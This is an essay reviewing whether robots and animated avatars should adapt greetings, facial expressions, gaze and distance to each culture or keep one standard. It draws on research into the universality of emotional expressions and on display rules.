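# Should robots and avatars adapt their expressions, gaze and gestures to each culture, or keep one standard?

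## The choice and the signals it concerns

An embodied AI is an AI system with a visible body, either a physical robot or an animated character on a screen. It communicates with its face, eyes, hands and position as well as with words. People in different places read these signals differently and disagree about which are polite, so designers have to decide whether an embodied AI should follow local custom or behave the same way everywhere.

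A robot at the reception desk of an international conference has to choose how to greet a visitor before the visitor has said a word. It can bow, hold out a hand or nod. It can meet the visitor's eyes for a moment or for several seconds, and it can wait a couple of meters away or come within arm's reach. Hussain, Bhura and colleagues (2026), in *S.E.A.G.R*, described a prototype that uses the visitor's conference badge to make most of these choices. A camera reads the badge, and the software looks up the visitor's nationality in a list of attendees. A Japanese visitor gets a bow, an Indian visitor a namaste (palms pressed together), a Thai visitor the similar wai, and Americans, Germans and Brazilians an offered hand. French and Nigerian visitors get a nod, and visitors from the United Arab Emirates get only a spoken greeting. The robot greets only people who stand between 0.5 and 2.5 meters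 away, and it backs away from anyone closer. If the badge matches nothing on the list, the robot nods, says hello and keeps a cautious distance. The design has no rule for gaze.

Hussain and colleagues ran no user studies, so it is unclear whether a Japanese visitor would prefer the bow to a plain hello. They also admitted that a bow or a namaste might seem patronizing coming from their machine, which does not look human.

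A greeting also involves more than a handshake or bow. In February 2012 NASA publicized a handshake between its humanoid Robonaut and an astronaut on the International Space Station. Arendsen (2012), in *Why the Robonaut handshake with ISS captain Burbank is not a greeting*, objected that the handshake was only the last phase of the pattern that the gesture scholar Adam Kendon had described. Two people sight each other, exchange a salutation at a distance, approach, and only then shake hands or bow. A robot can therefore get gaze or distance wrong before it reaches the final gesture.

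Nonverbal behavior includes facial expression, gaze, gesture, posture, touch and distance. Localization means changing a machine's behavior to suit the customs of a place, a group or a person. A single standard means using the same nonverbal behavior with everyone.

Culture is harder to define. In *Social Robots on a Global Stage*, Lim, Rooksby and Cross (2020) reviewed 50 studies of culture and robots and took culture to mean the values, norms and practices of a country. They conceded that the term has no easy definition and that anthropologists have criticized attempts to quantify its influence. They also found many of the studies too small to generalize from; one compared a single Japanese participant with a single Chinese participant. *A framework for Culture-aware Robots based on Fuzzy Logic* (2018) lists income alongside nationality among the factors that might shape a robot's behavior,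 and *Nonverbal Cues in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) adds generation. A safer definition of culture is therefore the values, norms and practices that a group of people share, whether or not the group is a country. Using a person's country to stand for their culture is a nationality proxy, and the badge in the conference example is a very pure case.

### Robots that already meet the public

Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counted more than 22,000 humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026, of which about 4,000, or 19%, went into service and guidance. By the end of September the year's total had passed 38,000, with most of the new growth coming from parks, shops and other public places, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). China has many of the most visible deployments. China Daily's *Robots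 wow travelers over weeklong holiday* (2026) reported that a theme park in Guangdong had bought more than 300 AgiBot robots for permanent use in welcoming and guiding visitors. In November seven robots served drinks to Chinese and foreign journalists at the APEC summit in Shenzhen, according to People's Daily Online's *Tech innovator advances embodied intelligence with productivity-oriented robots* (2026). Examples elsewhere are more scattered. A humanoid hotel assistant went on trial in Bratislava in July (Noviny.sk's *Robot, ktorý vás privíta*, 2026), and an AI-powered humanoid walked down Fifth Avenue in New York on December 3 (Digital Journal's *Humanoid AI robot seeks to win over skeptical New Yorkers*, 2026). Simpler machines have spread much further. KEENON has more than 100,000 service robots in over 70 countries and regions, according to a company press release, AAP's *Global Commercial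 Service Robot Shipments Leader KEENON Puts Humanoids to Work* (2026). All these figures cover only physical machines and leave out animated characters on phones and kiosks.

In *A Novel Greeting Selection System for a Culture-Adaptive Humanoid Robot*, Trovato, Zecca and colleagues (2015) modelled their robot on a foreigner learning the local manners. A Westerner new to Japan offers a hand or a hug, receives a bow, and after a few such meetings learns to bow. Their robot, ARMAR-IIIb, started with greeting rules from studies of Japanese society, met German participants, and revised its rules to suit them.

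Unlike a traveler, who learns manners at home and can decide on the spot to change them, a robot gets its manners from its makers, who may not notice that they are choosing anything. *A framework for Culture-aware Robots based on Fuzzy Logic* gives the example of designers who place a robot at the distance that seems right to them for a conversation between two people, unconsciously assuming that a robot should not be too far from a human. Even the learning in the German experiment depended on the makers' choices. ARMAR-IIIb did not watch for a bow in return. Instead, participants judged its greetings in written questionnaires, using questions the researchers had chosen.

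A robot's defaults are also copied across many units. AgiBot had built 20,000 humanoids by September 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Those machines belong to several product lines and need not all greet people alike, but even one popular model repeats its default distance from people wherever it is used. If a thousand units each met a hundred people a day, a badly chosen default would produce 100,000 uncomfortable encounters daily, while a tactless traveler causes only a handful. Copying also makes the fault easier to fix, because once the makers notice it, a single software update can correct it in every unit.

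### Four policies

Arguments over whether robots should "adapt to culture" tend to run together policies that have little in common.

Under a single standard, everyone gets the same behavior. Hussain and colleagues grant that human service staff mostly work this way. They open with a stock greeting and adjust once the customer has said something. Hussain and colleagues want more from a robot because it lacks the social awareness to adjust later, so a well-chosen opening matters more. That reason becomes weaker as robots get better at conversation, and the ones at the Guangdong theme park already chat with children. A single standard still reflects custom, since a robot that nods at everyone does so because some group of designers considers a nod mild.

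With one setting per country, the machine looks up a nationality and applies the matching rule. Its designers must first decide whether to use the country where the robot stands or the one the visitor comes from. The two are usually the same in a hotel that serves mostly local guests, but at the APEC media center they differed for the foreign journalists, who took drinks from the same seven robots as the Chinese journalists. Greetings also vary within a country, which the badge system can't account for because it has only one entry per nationality. The model that Trovato and colleagues built selects a bow, a nod, a raised hand, a handshake or a hug, and within any one culture the choice depends on gender, whether the meeting is private, public or at work, relative rank, and how well the two parties know each other.

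A robot that adapts to the individual follows each person's own preferences rather than their nationality. Hussain and colleagues suggest two ways to do this, neither of which their prototype uses. Attendees could state at registration how they wish a robot to greet them, or the robot could open with a neutral greeting and then follow the visitor's lead. *Paving the Way for Culturally Competent Robots* (2018) describes a system that still adapts to culture, though in more detail than a country setting would. It stores a person's cultural background as a list of factors, picks the greeting that best fits the profile, and updates itself from a questionnaire afterwards. Because the update changes the link between profiles and greetings, one visitor's dislike of a hug may stop the robot from hugging the next visitor with a similar profile, regardless of what that visitor would have liked. Adapting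 to individuals also has a drawback, because the robot must either know something about a stranger in advance or spend the first seconds finding out.

The remaining policy is to design signals for the machine's own body instead of copying human custom. One reason is that some robots can't physically perform human gestures. Trovato and colleagues had to drop the kiss from their list of greetings because ARMAR-IIIb has no mouth. Lewis, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Strings*, drew on puppetry instead, because puppeteers have long made non-human bodies expressive within the limits of physics. Their leading principle is breath. A slight, regular rise and fall makes a puppet or a robot seem alive, and a visible intake of breath before it lifts a box can signal to a human partner that it is about to move. Breath is attractive as a signal because it belongs to no nation's etiquette,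 but Lewis and colleagues ran no comparison between countries, so their work doesn't show whether people in different countries would read it alike. They drew their eight principles from five books, the puppeteer on their team and a focus group of three professionals, and they knew of no research on breath as a cue for coordinating joint work.

One encounter often won't reveal which policy a robot follows. A French visitor who gets a nod from the badge-reading robot can't tell whether it looked up France, failed to read the badge, or nods at everybody. The policies can also be combined. For example, a robot might start with a neutral greeting and then adapt to the visitor's own preference. Choosing among these policies applies pluralistic alignment to body language. Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to design AI that serves people with different values and customs, rather than one averaged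 set.

### Three questions for each signal

A robot could follow local custom in some channels and keep a single standard in others. The four channels are the face, gaze, distance and gesture. The better choice for each channel depends on whether people in different cultures give a signal the same meaning, whether they follow the same rule for using it, and how serious an error would be.

The meaning of a nod varies by culture. It signals agreement in Western countries, while people in Bulgaria read it as disagreement, according to *An Approach to Elicit Human-Understandable Robot Expressions to Support Human-Robot Interaction* (2024). The nod that serves as the supposedly harmless fallback in the conference design would probably cause no trouble as a greeting, but as a reply to "Is this the right train?" it could send someone the wrong way. The same paper proposes running one study with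 participants from several cultures to find the expressions that overlap. Its claim that this could make robots universally comprehensible goes too far, since an overlap among the groups studied doesn't show that other groups share it. According to *Nonverbal Cues in Human-Robot Interaction*, people in most of the world interpret the facial expressions of basic emotions similarly, but many other cues work only within a cultural group or an age cohort.

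People can agree on what a signal means and still disagree about when to use it. A German and a Japanese person may both recognize a bow as a respectful greeting but have quite different ideas about who should bow to whom. When cultures differ only in when they use a signal, a designer can keep its form and change when or how strongly the machine produces it. Changing the timing doesn't help if the meaning differs, so the designer has to choose a different signal or add a few words to the original.

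The signals differ most in how much harm an error can do. A bow to someone who expected a nod causes a moment's amusement. Offering a hand is riskier, because a person who does not touch strangers must then refuse it in front of others, and a visitor has to back away from a robot that comes too close. Errors are most serious with warnings. Lewis and colleagues cite evidence that a robot's body language can tell people when it is unsafe to come near, and someone who misreads that signal may get hurt. A robot can guess roughly at custom, or not guess at all, when an error would do little harm, but a signal that guards against injury has to work for whoever is there, including people whose badge the camera never read.

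The answer for one channel does not necessarily apply to another. A robot may bow correctly and still stand too close, so a study that finds people pleased with the bow is not evidence about the distance. Researchers have claimed a universal meaning for facial expressions more often than for signals in the other three channels, but other researchers dispute that claim.

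## How much of facial expression is shared

If people everywhere read a smile or a scowl the same way, a robot can use the same expressions with everyone. The best-known evidence that they do comes from Papua New Guinea. In the late 1960s, the American psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen worked there with the Fore, who had seen few Western films or magazines. They reasoned that the Fore were unlikely to have learned their expressions from Westerners, so any agreement between the two groups would suggest a shared human inheritance.

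The classic evidence for shared facial expressions is much stronger for some emotions than for others. Ekman and Friesen told short stories to 189 Fore adults and 130 Fore children, for example about someone facing a dangerous animal, and asked them to pick the photographed face that fitted. They mostly picked the predicted face. Ekman also asked some of the Fore to show how their own faces would look if they were the person in a story. He then played recordings of nine of them to 34 American students, who chose one of six emotion words for each face. The students chose the intended word 73% of the time for happiness, 68% for sadness, 51% for anger and 46% for disgust, according to *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019). Their results for surprise (27%) and fear (18%) were not reliably better than guessing.

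Basic emotion theory grew out of this work. Its early supporters held that anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise each have a typical facial expression that is the same in every culture. They accepted that people may hide or exaggerate an expression to follow display rules, the learned rules about when to show it. They also accepted that a shared expression can differ slightly from place to place, which is called an expression accent.

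Supporters have since extended the theory to other emotions. In *The interpersonal and intrapsychic functions of the pride expression*, Tracy and Witkower (2026) reviewed studies in which isolated villagers in Burkina Faso and Fiji recognized pride. The villagers in Burkina Faso could not read and did not know the faces of a US president or Tom Cruise. Judo athletes from 36 nations also showed the parts of the pride display, such as a raised head and an expanded chest, more often after winning an Olympic match than after losing one. Athletes blind from birth did the same, and they cannot have copied the display by sight. The athletes are better evidence than the villagers in one respect, because nobody had to match a picture to a word. However, viewers recognize pride only if they see an expanded posture or at least an upward tilt of the head, so a fixed face on a screen could not express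 it.

### A vocabulary for facial movement

Calling a face angry already interprets it, so researchers who want to test what an expression means must first describe it in neutral terms. Most of them use the Facial Action Coding System, which Ekman and Friesen published in 1978. It breaks an expression down into action units, which are numbered movements of particular muscles. Action unit 4 lowers the brow, 6 raises the cheeks, and 12 pulls up the corners of the lips. Units 6 and 12 together make a Duchenne smile. Experiments have shown that people can produce this smile on purpose, although psychologists long took it for the mark of genuine happiness. Animators can use the same action units to control a character's face.

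One movement can have several meanings. A quick raise of the eyebrows combines units 1 and 2, a pair that researchers have included in the proposed expressions of surprise, fear, sympathy and awe. The Austrian ethologist Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt, whose observations Barrett and colleagues discussed, saw people use the movement to greet, to thank, to start flirting and, in Samoa and elsewhere in the Pacific, to say "yes".

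### What a list of labels does to the score

The American students who judged the Fore recordings had to choose from six words. This is a forced-choice task, and it can make people look more perceptive than they are. Suppose a viewer can tell pleasant faces from the rest and nothing more. The viewer sees six faces, one per emotion, and picks from six words, of which only "happiness" is pleasant. The smile is easy. For each of the other five faces the viewer guesses among five words and is right one time in five. The average score is

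(1 + 5 × 1/5) / 6 = 2/6, or 33%,

against 17% for someone who guesses blindly. Now suppose the viewer can also tell a low-energy face from a high-energy one, and that "sadness" is the only low-energy word among the five. Sadness becomes easy too, and the viewer guesses among four words for the other four faces. The score rises to (2 + 4 × 1/4) / 6, or 50%. On the scale that Barrett and colleagues adopted, agreement of 41% to 69% counts as moderate evidence of universality. A viewer who cannot tell anger, disgust, fear and surprise apart could therefore supply moderate evidence that all six expressions are universal. Crossing off words already used would raise the score further.

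The alternative is free labeling, in which people describe a face in their own words. Maria Gendron and colleagues asked two groups of Himba adults in Namibia (28 and 26 people) to sort posed faces by feeling and to describe what they saw. The Himba rarely confused pleasant faces with unpleasant ones, but they also rarely named the emotion that basic emotion theory predicts. They often described an action instead, such as "smiling", "looking" or "smelling", whereas Americans more often named a feeling.

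In the Trobriand Islands, which also belong to Papua New Guinea, Carlos Crivelli and colleagues showed adolescents photographs that Ekman had taken of the Fore going about their daily lives. One group of 32 labeled the faces freely, and another group of 24 chose from nine words. Barrett and colleagues reported that neither group matched Ekman's labels more often than expected by chance. Yet the Trobrianders largely agreed with Americans about how pleasant and how energetic the faces were.

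Simhon, Meiran and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Valence and Arousal*, took such results to mean that when people describe faces freely, they agree across cultures only on valence (how pleasant the feeling is) and arousal (how energetic it is). That may be too strong, because free labeling has its own biases. A person who says "smiling" may also see happiness but not think it worth mentioning, and a researcher has to decide which answers in another language count as correct. The photographs of the Fore were also unposed, and unposed faces are hard to read even within one culture.

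In basic emotion theory, wide eyes and a gasping mouth express fear. Trobriand adolescents consistently saw this face as a threat, the look of someone about to attack, and there is similar evidence from the Maori of New Zealand. A poor test or a vague vocabulary doesn't easily explain this result, because either would produce scattered answers, and the adolescents agreed on a different meaning.

### Posed and unposed faces

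Nearly all the early photographs showed expressions posed on request. For spontaneous expressions, Barrett and colleagues drew on a statistical summary of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, in which researchers provoked an emotion and recorded what the face did. The expression that textbooks assign to the emotion appeared in 22% of the emotional episodes on average, and the rates for individual emotions ranged from 11% to 35%.

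Crivelli and colleagues found a Duchenne smile on only 8 of 55 winning judo fighters, and all 8 were interacting with someone at the time. In a second sample, 25 of 119 winners showed one. These results are compatible with the research on pride, because a display can be more common among winners than among losers and still be missing from most winners. Supporters of universality usually test whether an expression matches a feeling more often than chance, while Barrett and colleagues apply a much stricter test, which is whether the expression is dependable enough to identify the feeling.

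In *Emotions are perceived differently from posed and spontaneous facial expressions*, Cong, Yurdum and colleagues (2025) had the same people pose eight emotions and recall real events that had made them feel those emotions. Among the 2,408 viewers, Westerners and non-Westerners alike recognized emotions much better from the poses than from the spontaneous expressions. Experiments with posed faces therefore overstate how well people read each other's expressions in ordinary life.

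Researchers have studied whether cultures differ in making facial expressions far less than whether they differ in recognizing them. In *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, Gallant, Mazerolle and colleagues (2026) found only 21 studies to review. Fifteen looked at spontaneous expressions (one of these also looked at posed ones), four looked only at posed expressions, and two used images from the internet. Gallant and colleagues concluded that posed expressions vary more across cultures than spontaneous ones, which are largely the same. For example, 11-month-old American, Chinese and Japanese infants made broadly similar faces when researchers held their arms.

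The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is thinner than a count of 21 suggests. By the review's tally, nine of the fifteen studies of spontaneous faces found some cultural difference, though mostly in how often or how strongly people made an expression. Some samples also appear more than once. Three of the papers used athletes from the 2004 Olympics, and two report on the same number of Hmong and European American students. Most comparisons involve North Americans, Europeans and East Asians. Barrett and colleagues found no study that measured spontaneous facial movements during emotional events in small, remote societies.

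Gallant and colleagues find that spontaneous facial expressions are much alike across cultures, and Barrett and colleagues find that they are a poor guide to emotion. Both can be right. If people in Amsterdam and Beijing both scowl a minority of the times they are angry and do various other things with their faces the rest of the time, the two cities are alike, but a scowl is an unreliable sign of anger in both.

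### Counting faces by the million

Small samples and short lists of words limit most of this research. Two large projects used machine learning to overcome both limits. According to Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game*, Alan Cowen and colleagues published the first in *Nature*. English-speaking raters in India labeled 186,744 short video clips of faces, and the researchers trained a neural network to apply 16 of these labels, such as "triumph" and "pain". They then ran it on six million videos from 144 countries, while other networks identified the context of each video. The same expressions appeared in the same situations across 12 world regions, such as "triumph" with sports, "amusement" with practical jokes, and "pain" with weight lifting.

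Lisa Feldman Barrett, who led the 2019 review, objected in Scientific American that all the raters came from one culture and had to choose from a list of emotion words. Her objection limits what the labels mean, but much of the result doesn't depend on them. If "triumph" were renamed "pattern 7", pattern 7 would still appear at sporting events around the world. The study can't show whether people in each region understand that pattern the same way. It would also miss any expression that matters in, say, Bolivia but that the raters had no label for.

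In the second project, *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, Brooks, Kim and colleagues (2024) asked people directly. They started with 4,659 photographs of faces, most from everyday or emotional situations. In China, Ethiopia, India, South Africa, the United States and Venezuela, 5,833 people copied the expressions in front of a webcam and rated what each one meant, using 48 terms for emotions and mental states. This produced 423,193 mimicked expressions. Other participants rated mimicked faces from their own country.

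The researchers then trained a neural network to predict, from a mimicked face, what people in each country had said about that expression. Because random participants had copied each photograph, the network could not rely on the age, sex or surroundings of the original person. It was given no translations between the countries' words and treated them as separate outputs, so it could have linked the same face to "joy" in one country and "sadness" in another.

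The network found 28 distinct dimensions, which are patterns of facial movement that reliably carried meaning in at least one country. Brooks and colleagues reported strong evidence of universality for 21 of them. Twelve, including anger, disgust, fear, joy, pain and tiredness, matched direct translations of the same word in all six countries. Four matched near-synonyms, such as "love" in one country and "romance" in another. The remaining five, which include confusion and interest, showed a similar association in every country, but it was not statistically significant in Ethiopia, where the sample was smallest. A stricter count would exclude these five, leaving 16. Among the other seven dimensions, one expression meant awkwardness in three countries, determination in Ethiopia and craving in Venezuela. Across all 28, the six countries shared an average of 63% of the variation in meaning.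 The other 37% combines cultural differences, imperfect translation and sampling error, which the study could not separate.

This is the best evidence so far that agreement goes beyond pleasant and unpleasant. With 48 terms to choose from, forced choice inflates agreement much less. If half the terms were pleasant, a viewer who could tell only that a face was pleasant and picked one term would hit the expected one about 4% of the time. But Brooks and several colleagues worked at Hume AI, a company that develops AI to interpret emotional expression and so has a commercial interest in faces having stable meanings. The participants also all had to be able to take an online survey with a webcam. They may agree partly because they have watched the same films and used the same emoji, an explanation Ekman went to Papua New Guinea to rule out.

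### Four common patterns and many accents

Rachael Jack and colleagues in Glasgow found a smaller number of shared patterns, four. They showed Western European and East Asian participants random facial movements on a computer-generated face and used the answers to work out which movements each person expected for more than 60 emotions. Gosetti and Jack (2026) report in *Data-driven psychophysical methods to diversify SIAs and address bias* that the four patterns underlay the whole set in both cultures. Barrett and colleagues reproduced these patterns with the British and Chinese emotion words that went with them, some of which appear here.

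| Movements in both cultures | Some British words | Some Chinese words, translated |
|---|---|---|
| Cheeks raised, lip corners pulled up | delighted, happy, pride, contempt | joyful, glad, pride, embarrassed |
| Brow lowered, lips stretched and pressed, eyes closed | scared, miserable, sad, shame | afraid, grief, worry, shame |
| Outer brows and upper eyelids raised, jaw dropped | ecstatic, surprised, terrified | amazed, alarmed and panicky, fear |
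| Eyelids tightened, nose wrinkled, lower lip pulled down | hate, disgust, rage | disgusted, furious, indignant |

The patterns are broad enough that, in Britain, raised eyelids and a dropped jaw cover both ecstasy and terror. Viewers need further movements or some context to tell the two apart. Some of these further movements are specific to a culture, and these are the expression accents. Western Europeans and East Asians both expect delight to include a smile and raised cheeks, but Western Europeans also expect raised eyebrows and a gaping mouth, while East Asians expect a calmer expression. For rage, both expect a wrinkled nose and bared teeth. Western Europeans also expect a scowl, and East Asians a gaping mouth. So an animator who gives a character a gaping mouth is adding a Western accent to delight but an East Asian accent to rage.

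People also show accents when they pose. In one study that Gallant and colleagues reviewed, 108 students in China, India, Japan, South Korea and the United States acted out 22 emotions. The core movements were much the same, but the researchers also counted 104 accents, including an open-mouthed pucker of the lips in India and a lowered head in China. For awe, the students imagined coming upon a huge waterfall. Keltner and Monroy (2026), who support basic emotion theory, report in *The expression of awe* that people in the five countries shared 63% of the elements of the expression, and that culture accounted for 14% of what any one person did. Much of the remainder presumably came from differences between individuals, which a setting per country would not capture.

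Cultural accents in facial expression may affect how strong an emotion seems as well as which emotion people see. Chen, Messinger and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural facial expressions dynamically convey emotion category and intensity information*, had 60 East Asian and 60 Western European viewers each judge 2,400 random facial animations. They separated the movements that conveyed the emotion from those that conveyed its intensity, then used a statistical model to test whether one culture's expectations would work for faces built on the other's. The model correctly identified happiness, surprise and sadness across cultures, but not their intensity. It classified anger as strong but mistook it for another emotion. Its predictions across cultures were less accurate overall for fear and disgust. No viewer in this comparison looked at faces built for the other culture, so the misunderstandings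 are the model's predictions.

If cultural accents in facial expression matter, people should read faces from their own culture best. Psychologists call this the in-group advantage, and a much-cited 2002 summary put it at 9% on average. But if Chinese viewers read Chinese faces better than Dutch ones, they may know the accent, or those particular Chinese faces may be clearer. To tell which, a researcher has to show both sets of faces to both Chinese and Dutch viewers.

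In *Testing the Ingroup Advantage in Emotion Perception*, Cong, Yurdum and colleagues (2025) tested 1,500 Dutch and Chinese adults, who each judged 64 short clips. With posed faces, the Dutch outscored the Chinese by about five percentage points on Dutch expressions and about two on Chinese expressions. Both groups found the Chinese faces easier to read. The larger Dutch lead on Dutch faces may be a trace of an in-group effect, but the mutual advantage that the researchers had predicted did not appear for either posed or spontaneous expressions. They noted that if they had tested only Chinese viewers, they would have wrongly reported an in-group advantage. Earlier studies of spontaneous faces disagree, and one of Canadian and Chinese viewers did find an advantage for anger and disgust. On this evidence, any in-group effect is small and gives only weak support for matching a robot's face to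 each user's culture.

### Why the two camps talk past each other

Much of the disagreement comes from treating different measurements as answers to one question. Researchers can study what a face reveals about a person's feelings, what observers infer from it, or what people in a given culture do with their faces. The *Nature* study measured which facial expressions occur in which situations. Brooks and colleagues measured what observers infer, and said explicitly that they weren't looking for proof of an underlying feeling. The 22% figure concerns what faces reveal, not whether viewers agree about them, so everyone could read a scowl as anger even if scowling were a poor guide to who is angry.

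The camps disagree less about what faces reveal than their rhetoric suggests. Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024), some of whom also worked at Hume AI, belong to the camp that finds a great deal of universality. For *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, they recorded 45,231 facial reactions to 2,185 emotional videos, mainly in North America, Europe and Japan, and used them to predict how each video made people feel on average. Predictions from one person's face were poor, with a correlation of 0.26 in the United States and 0.14 in Japan, where 1 would be perfect. When they averaged many people's faces, the correlation rose to 0.70 and 0.80. Participants were told to be expressive, so the faces of people watching alone at home would probably reveal less.

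A face may also contain information that no observer uses. Simhon and colleagues filmed 110 Israeli students with ordinary, near-infrared and thermal cameras, which picked up changes in blood flow and skin temperature. A computer used these recordings to identify which of five kinds of video a student was watching. It was right 44% of the time, against 20% by chance, and valence and arousal did not fully explain its success. This result supports the view that distinct emotions have distinct bodily states, but it doesn't show what people understand from a visible expression.

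### What a designed face needs

No one has shown that robots or animated characters have feelings for their faces to reveal, so designers don't have to reproduce how people really look when they are happy. The weak link between human expressions and feelings is therefore not an obstacle for them. Every expression on a designed face is posed, and viewers recognize posed expressions best. Posed expressions also vary more between cultures. Among Dutch and Chinese viewers, however, posing made expressions much clearer and the cultural differences came to a few percentage points, so clear, deliberate expressions look like a sensible starting point.

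What observers infer from an expression matters most for a machine that has to be understood. The designer of a hotel robot needs guests to agree on what a smile means, whether that agreement comes from evolution or from television. For people who live much of their lives online, the work of Brooks and colleagues supports using one basic set of expressions for joy, sadness, pain, tiredness and perhaps confusion, which a robot could use to show that it has not understood. The support is weaker for people with little exposure to global media, and for machines whose faces have only a few moving parts, since these studies used human faces.

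The subtler the message, the less a facial expression can convey it alone, so a robot should say "I am a little disappointed" rather than rely on its face to show it. Fearful expressions need particular care, because a Trobriand listener might think that a companion robot gasping in sympathy at a frightening story was about to attack. Designers would do better to give warnings through words, lights or movement away from the danger, and use the face only as a supplement.

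When studies of spontaneous facial expressions find cultural differences, these are mostly in how strong and how frequent the expressions are. A robot or avatar can therefore use the same form of smile in every country, and its designers need only decide how broad and how frequent the smile should be.

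## When an expression is shown: display rules

How broadly and how often people smile depends partly on display rules, which cover when to show an emotion and, as Ekman (1993) put it, who can show it and to whom. On this account, a situation prompts an emotion, the emotion starts an expression, and a learned rule then acts on the expression before anyone sees it or a moment afterwards. Someone who opens a disappointing present in front of the giver may let the disappointment show, show less of it, keep a neutral face or cover it with a smile. Other rules call for exaggerating an expression or qualifying it with a second one, such as a rueful smile after a flash of anger. *Emotion Norms, Display Rules, and Regulation in the Akan Society of Ghana* also lists fabrication, which is showing an emotion that one doesn't feel at all.

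Some display rules are widely shared. In *Culture and Emotional Expression*, Matsumoto described photographs of judo athletes from 35 countries at the 2004 Olympics. None of the silver medalists smiled when they lost the final. At the medal ceremony later that day, 54 of the 56 medalists smiled, though the silver medalists' smiles were more often tight or mixed with sadness. Matsumoto found no cultural difference at either moment. A later analysis of the same athletes, which Gallant and colleagues reviewed, did find a difference in the seconds after the first reaction. Athletes from collectivist countries, which put group harmony ahead of individual wishes, masked their expressions more than athletes from individualist countries, which do the reverse.

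### The stressful films

The idea of display rules became famous largely through an experiment in Wallace Friesen's 1972 doctoral thesis, which Ekman supervised. Friesen showed stressful films to a total of 50 American and Japanese students and secretly filmed their faces. When they watched alone, the two groups reacted similarly. Matsumoto gives a correlation of 0.88 between how often the Americans and the Japanese showed each emotion. In company, the Americans kept showing negative expressions, while many of the Japanese smiled. Ekman concluded that the expressions students made alone were biological and universal, and that the difference in company came from a Japanese rule against showing negative feelings to others.

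This account, which Gallant and colleagues still gave in 2026, is incomplete. Crivelli and Fridlund pointed out in *Inside-Out* that the thesis has three conditions: the students watched alone, then with the experimenter in the room, and then again while the experimenter interviewed them. The Japanese and American students' expressions differed only during the interview. They were similar when the experimenter merely sat and watched with them, although Ekman's theory predicted a difference as soon as anyone else was there.

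In a 2017 reply, Ekman acknowledged the missing condition and counted the extra similarity as further evidence of universality. But he said that the interview came before the joint viewing and that the difference emerged during the viewing. Crivelli and Fridlund say this account contradicts the thesis.

Alan Fridlund also challenged the assumption that people follow no social rules when alone. Fridlund (1991) had people watch a pleasant video alone, alone while believing that a friend nearby was busy with something else, alone while believing that a friend was watching the same video in another room, or with a friend. People smiled more in the more social situations but did not report feeling happier. Fridlund argued that people often imagine an audience when they are alone, and that they will treat even a doll, a houseplant or an errant golf ball as company. In his view, people smile to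 communicate with others and need not feel any emotion to do so. Ekman accepted in 1997 that some people may follow display rules even when alone. Crivelli and Fridlund consider this concession nearly fatal to Ekman's account, because it leaves no way to identify an expression that display rules have not affected.

Other supporters of basic emotion theory have since moved closer to Fridlund's view. In *Debate* (Cordaro, Fridlund and colleagues, 2015), Dacher Keltner and Daniel Cordaro agreed that signaling an intention is critical to an emotional expression, but held that the intention and the feeling usually occur together.

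Fridlund's criticism weakens the theory more than its practical use. By his own account of Friesen's thesis, Japanese and American students did behave differently when a person in authority talked to them, and social robots also talk to people. But Friesen never asked the students what they felt. The Japanese students may have been hiding distress, less distressed by the third viewing, or smiling out of courtesy to the person asking the questions.

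In *Idiocentric and allocentric differences in emotional expression, experience, and the coherence between*, Matsumoto and Kupperbusch (2001) partly filled this gap by asking participants what they felt. Forty European American women, sorted by questionnaire into a more collectivist and a less collectivist group, watched pleasant and unpleasant films alone. They then watched the films again, half the women alone and half with "the professor in charge of the research" sitting across the room. Afterwards, 183 students watched silent clips of the women's faces and rated the emotions from 1 to 9. During a film of an amputation, the more collectivist women scored 2.11 for happiness when alone and 3.66 with the professor there, while their sadness score fell from 4.42 to 2.67. The less collectivist women hardly changed, going from 1.55 to 1.74 for happiness. Yet the two groups reported the same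 feelings.

This is better evidence of masking than Friesen's, and it comes from women of a single nationality, whom a country setting would treat alike. But it is fragile, because each group in each condition had only ten women and the main significance tests treated the raters, not the women, as the sample. The tests are therefore some evidence that other raters would see the same thing in these women, but little evidence of how other women would behave. The more collectivist women also looked slightly less happy at a film of a puppy when the professor was present, which a rule for keeping the peace is unlikely to require.

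### Differences between countries and between people

Matsumoto and other colleagues later surveyed display rules among more than 5,000 people in 32 countries, according to *Children's Self-Regulation in Cultural Contexts*. People in every country endorsed some control over their expressions and favored showing more to people close to them than to outsiders. People in more individualist countries favored more expression overall than people elsewhere. They were readier to show any emotion to family and friends, but with outsiders they were readier to show happiness and less ready to show negative emotions, which is close to the rule an American hotel gives its front-desk staff.

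Individualism may not be why people in some countries express more emotion. *Emotion displays in media* cites a statistical summary of 190 studies from 29 countries, in which people also expressed more where there was more democracy, stability and respect for human rights. These conditions tend to occur together, and 29 countries are too few to separate their effects with any confidence. Crivelli and Fridlund also object that questionnaires record what people think their culture allows, not a mechanism that changes their facial expressions.

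A country average can also mislead about a particular audience. *Children's Self-Regulation in Cultural Contexts* describes a comparison in which Iranian children were more inclined than Dutch children to mask their emotions in front of family, but hid them less often from other children. A robot with a single "Iranian" level of expression would be wrong in one of the two settings.

In *Large-Scale Observational Evidence of Cross-Cultural Differences in Facial Behavior*, Daniel McDuff and colleagues (2017) used software to measure the facial expressions of 740,984 people in 12 countries as they watched advertisements. People in more individualist countries furrowed their brows more. They also smiled more in market research facilities, but at home people from more collectivist countries smiled more. Collectivist cultures may have a rule that restrains smiling among strangers and relaxes at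 home, though the people recorded at home may also differ in other ways from those who visited a facility. Either way, a robot or avatar can't safely rely on a rule that people in a given country smile less, because the difference between countries reversed with the setting.

Cowen and colleagues' study of reactions to emotional videos gives the clearest estimate of how much of the cultural difference in expression is a difference in strength. When a model trained to predict feelings from Americans' faces was applied to Japanese faces, the correlation between predicted and reported feelings was only 0.01. The researchers then rescaled each facial pattern by its usual level and spread within each country. The correlation rose to 0.67, compared with 0.80 for a model trained on Japanese faces. For a model trained on Japanese faces and applied to American ones, rescaling raised the correlation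 from 0.54 to 0.61. The researchers estimated that the two countries shared 16% of the variation in what expressions meant before rescaling and 81% after it.

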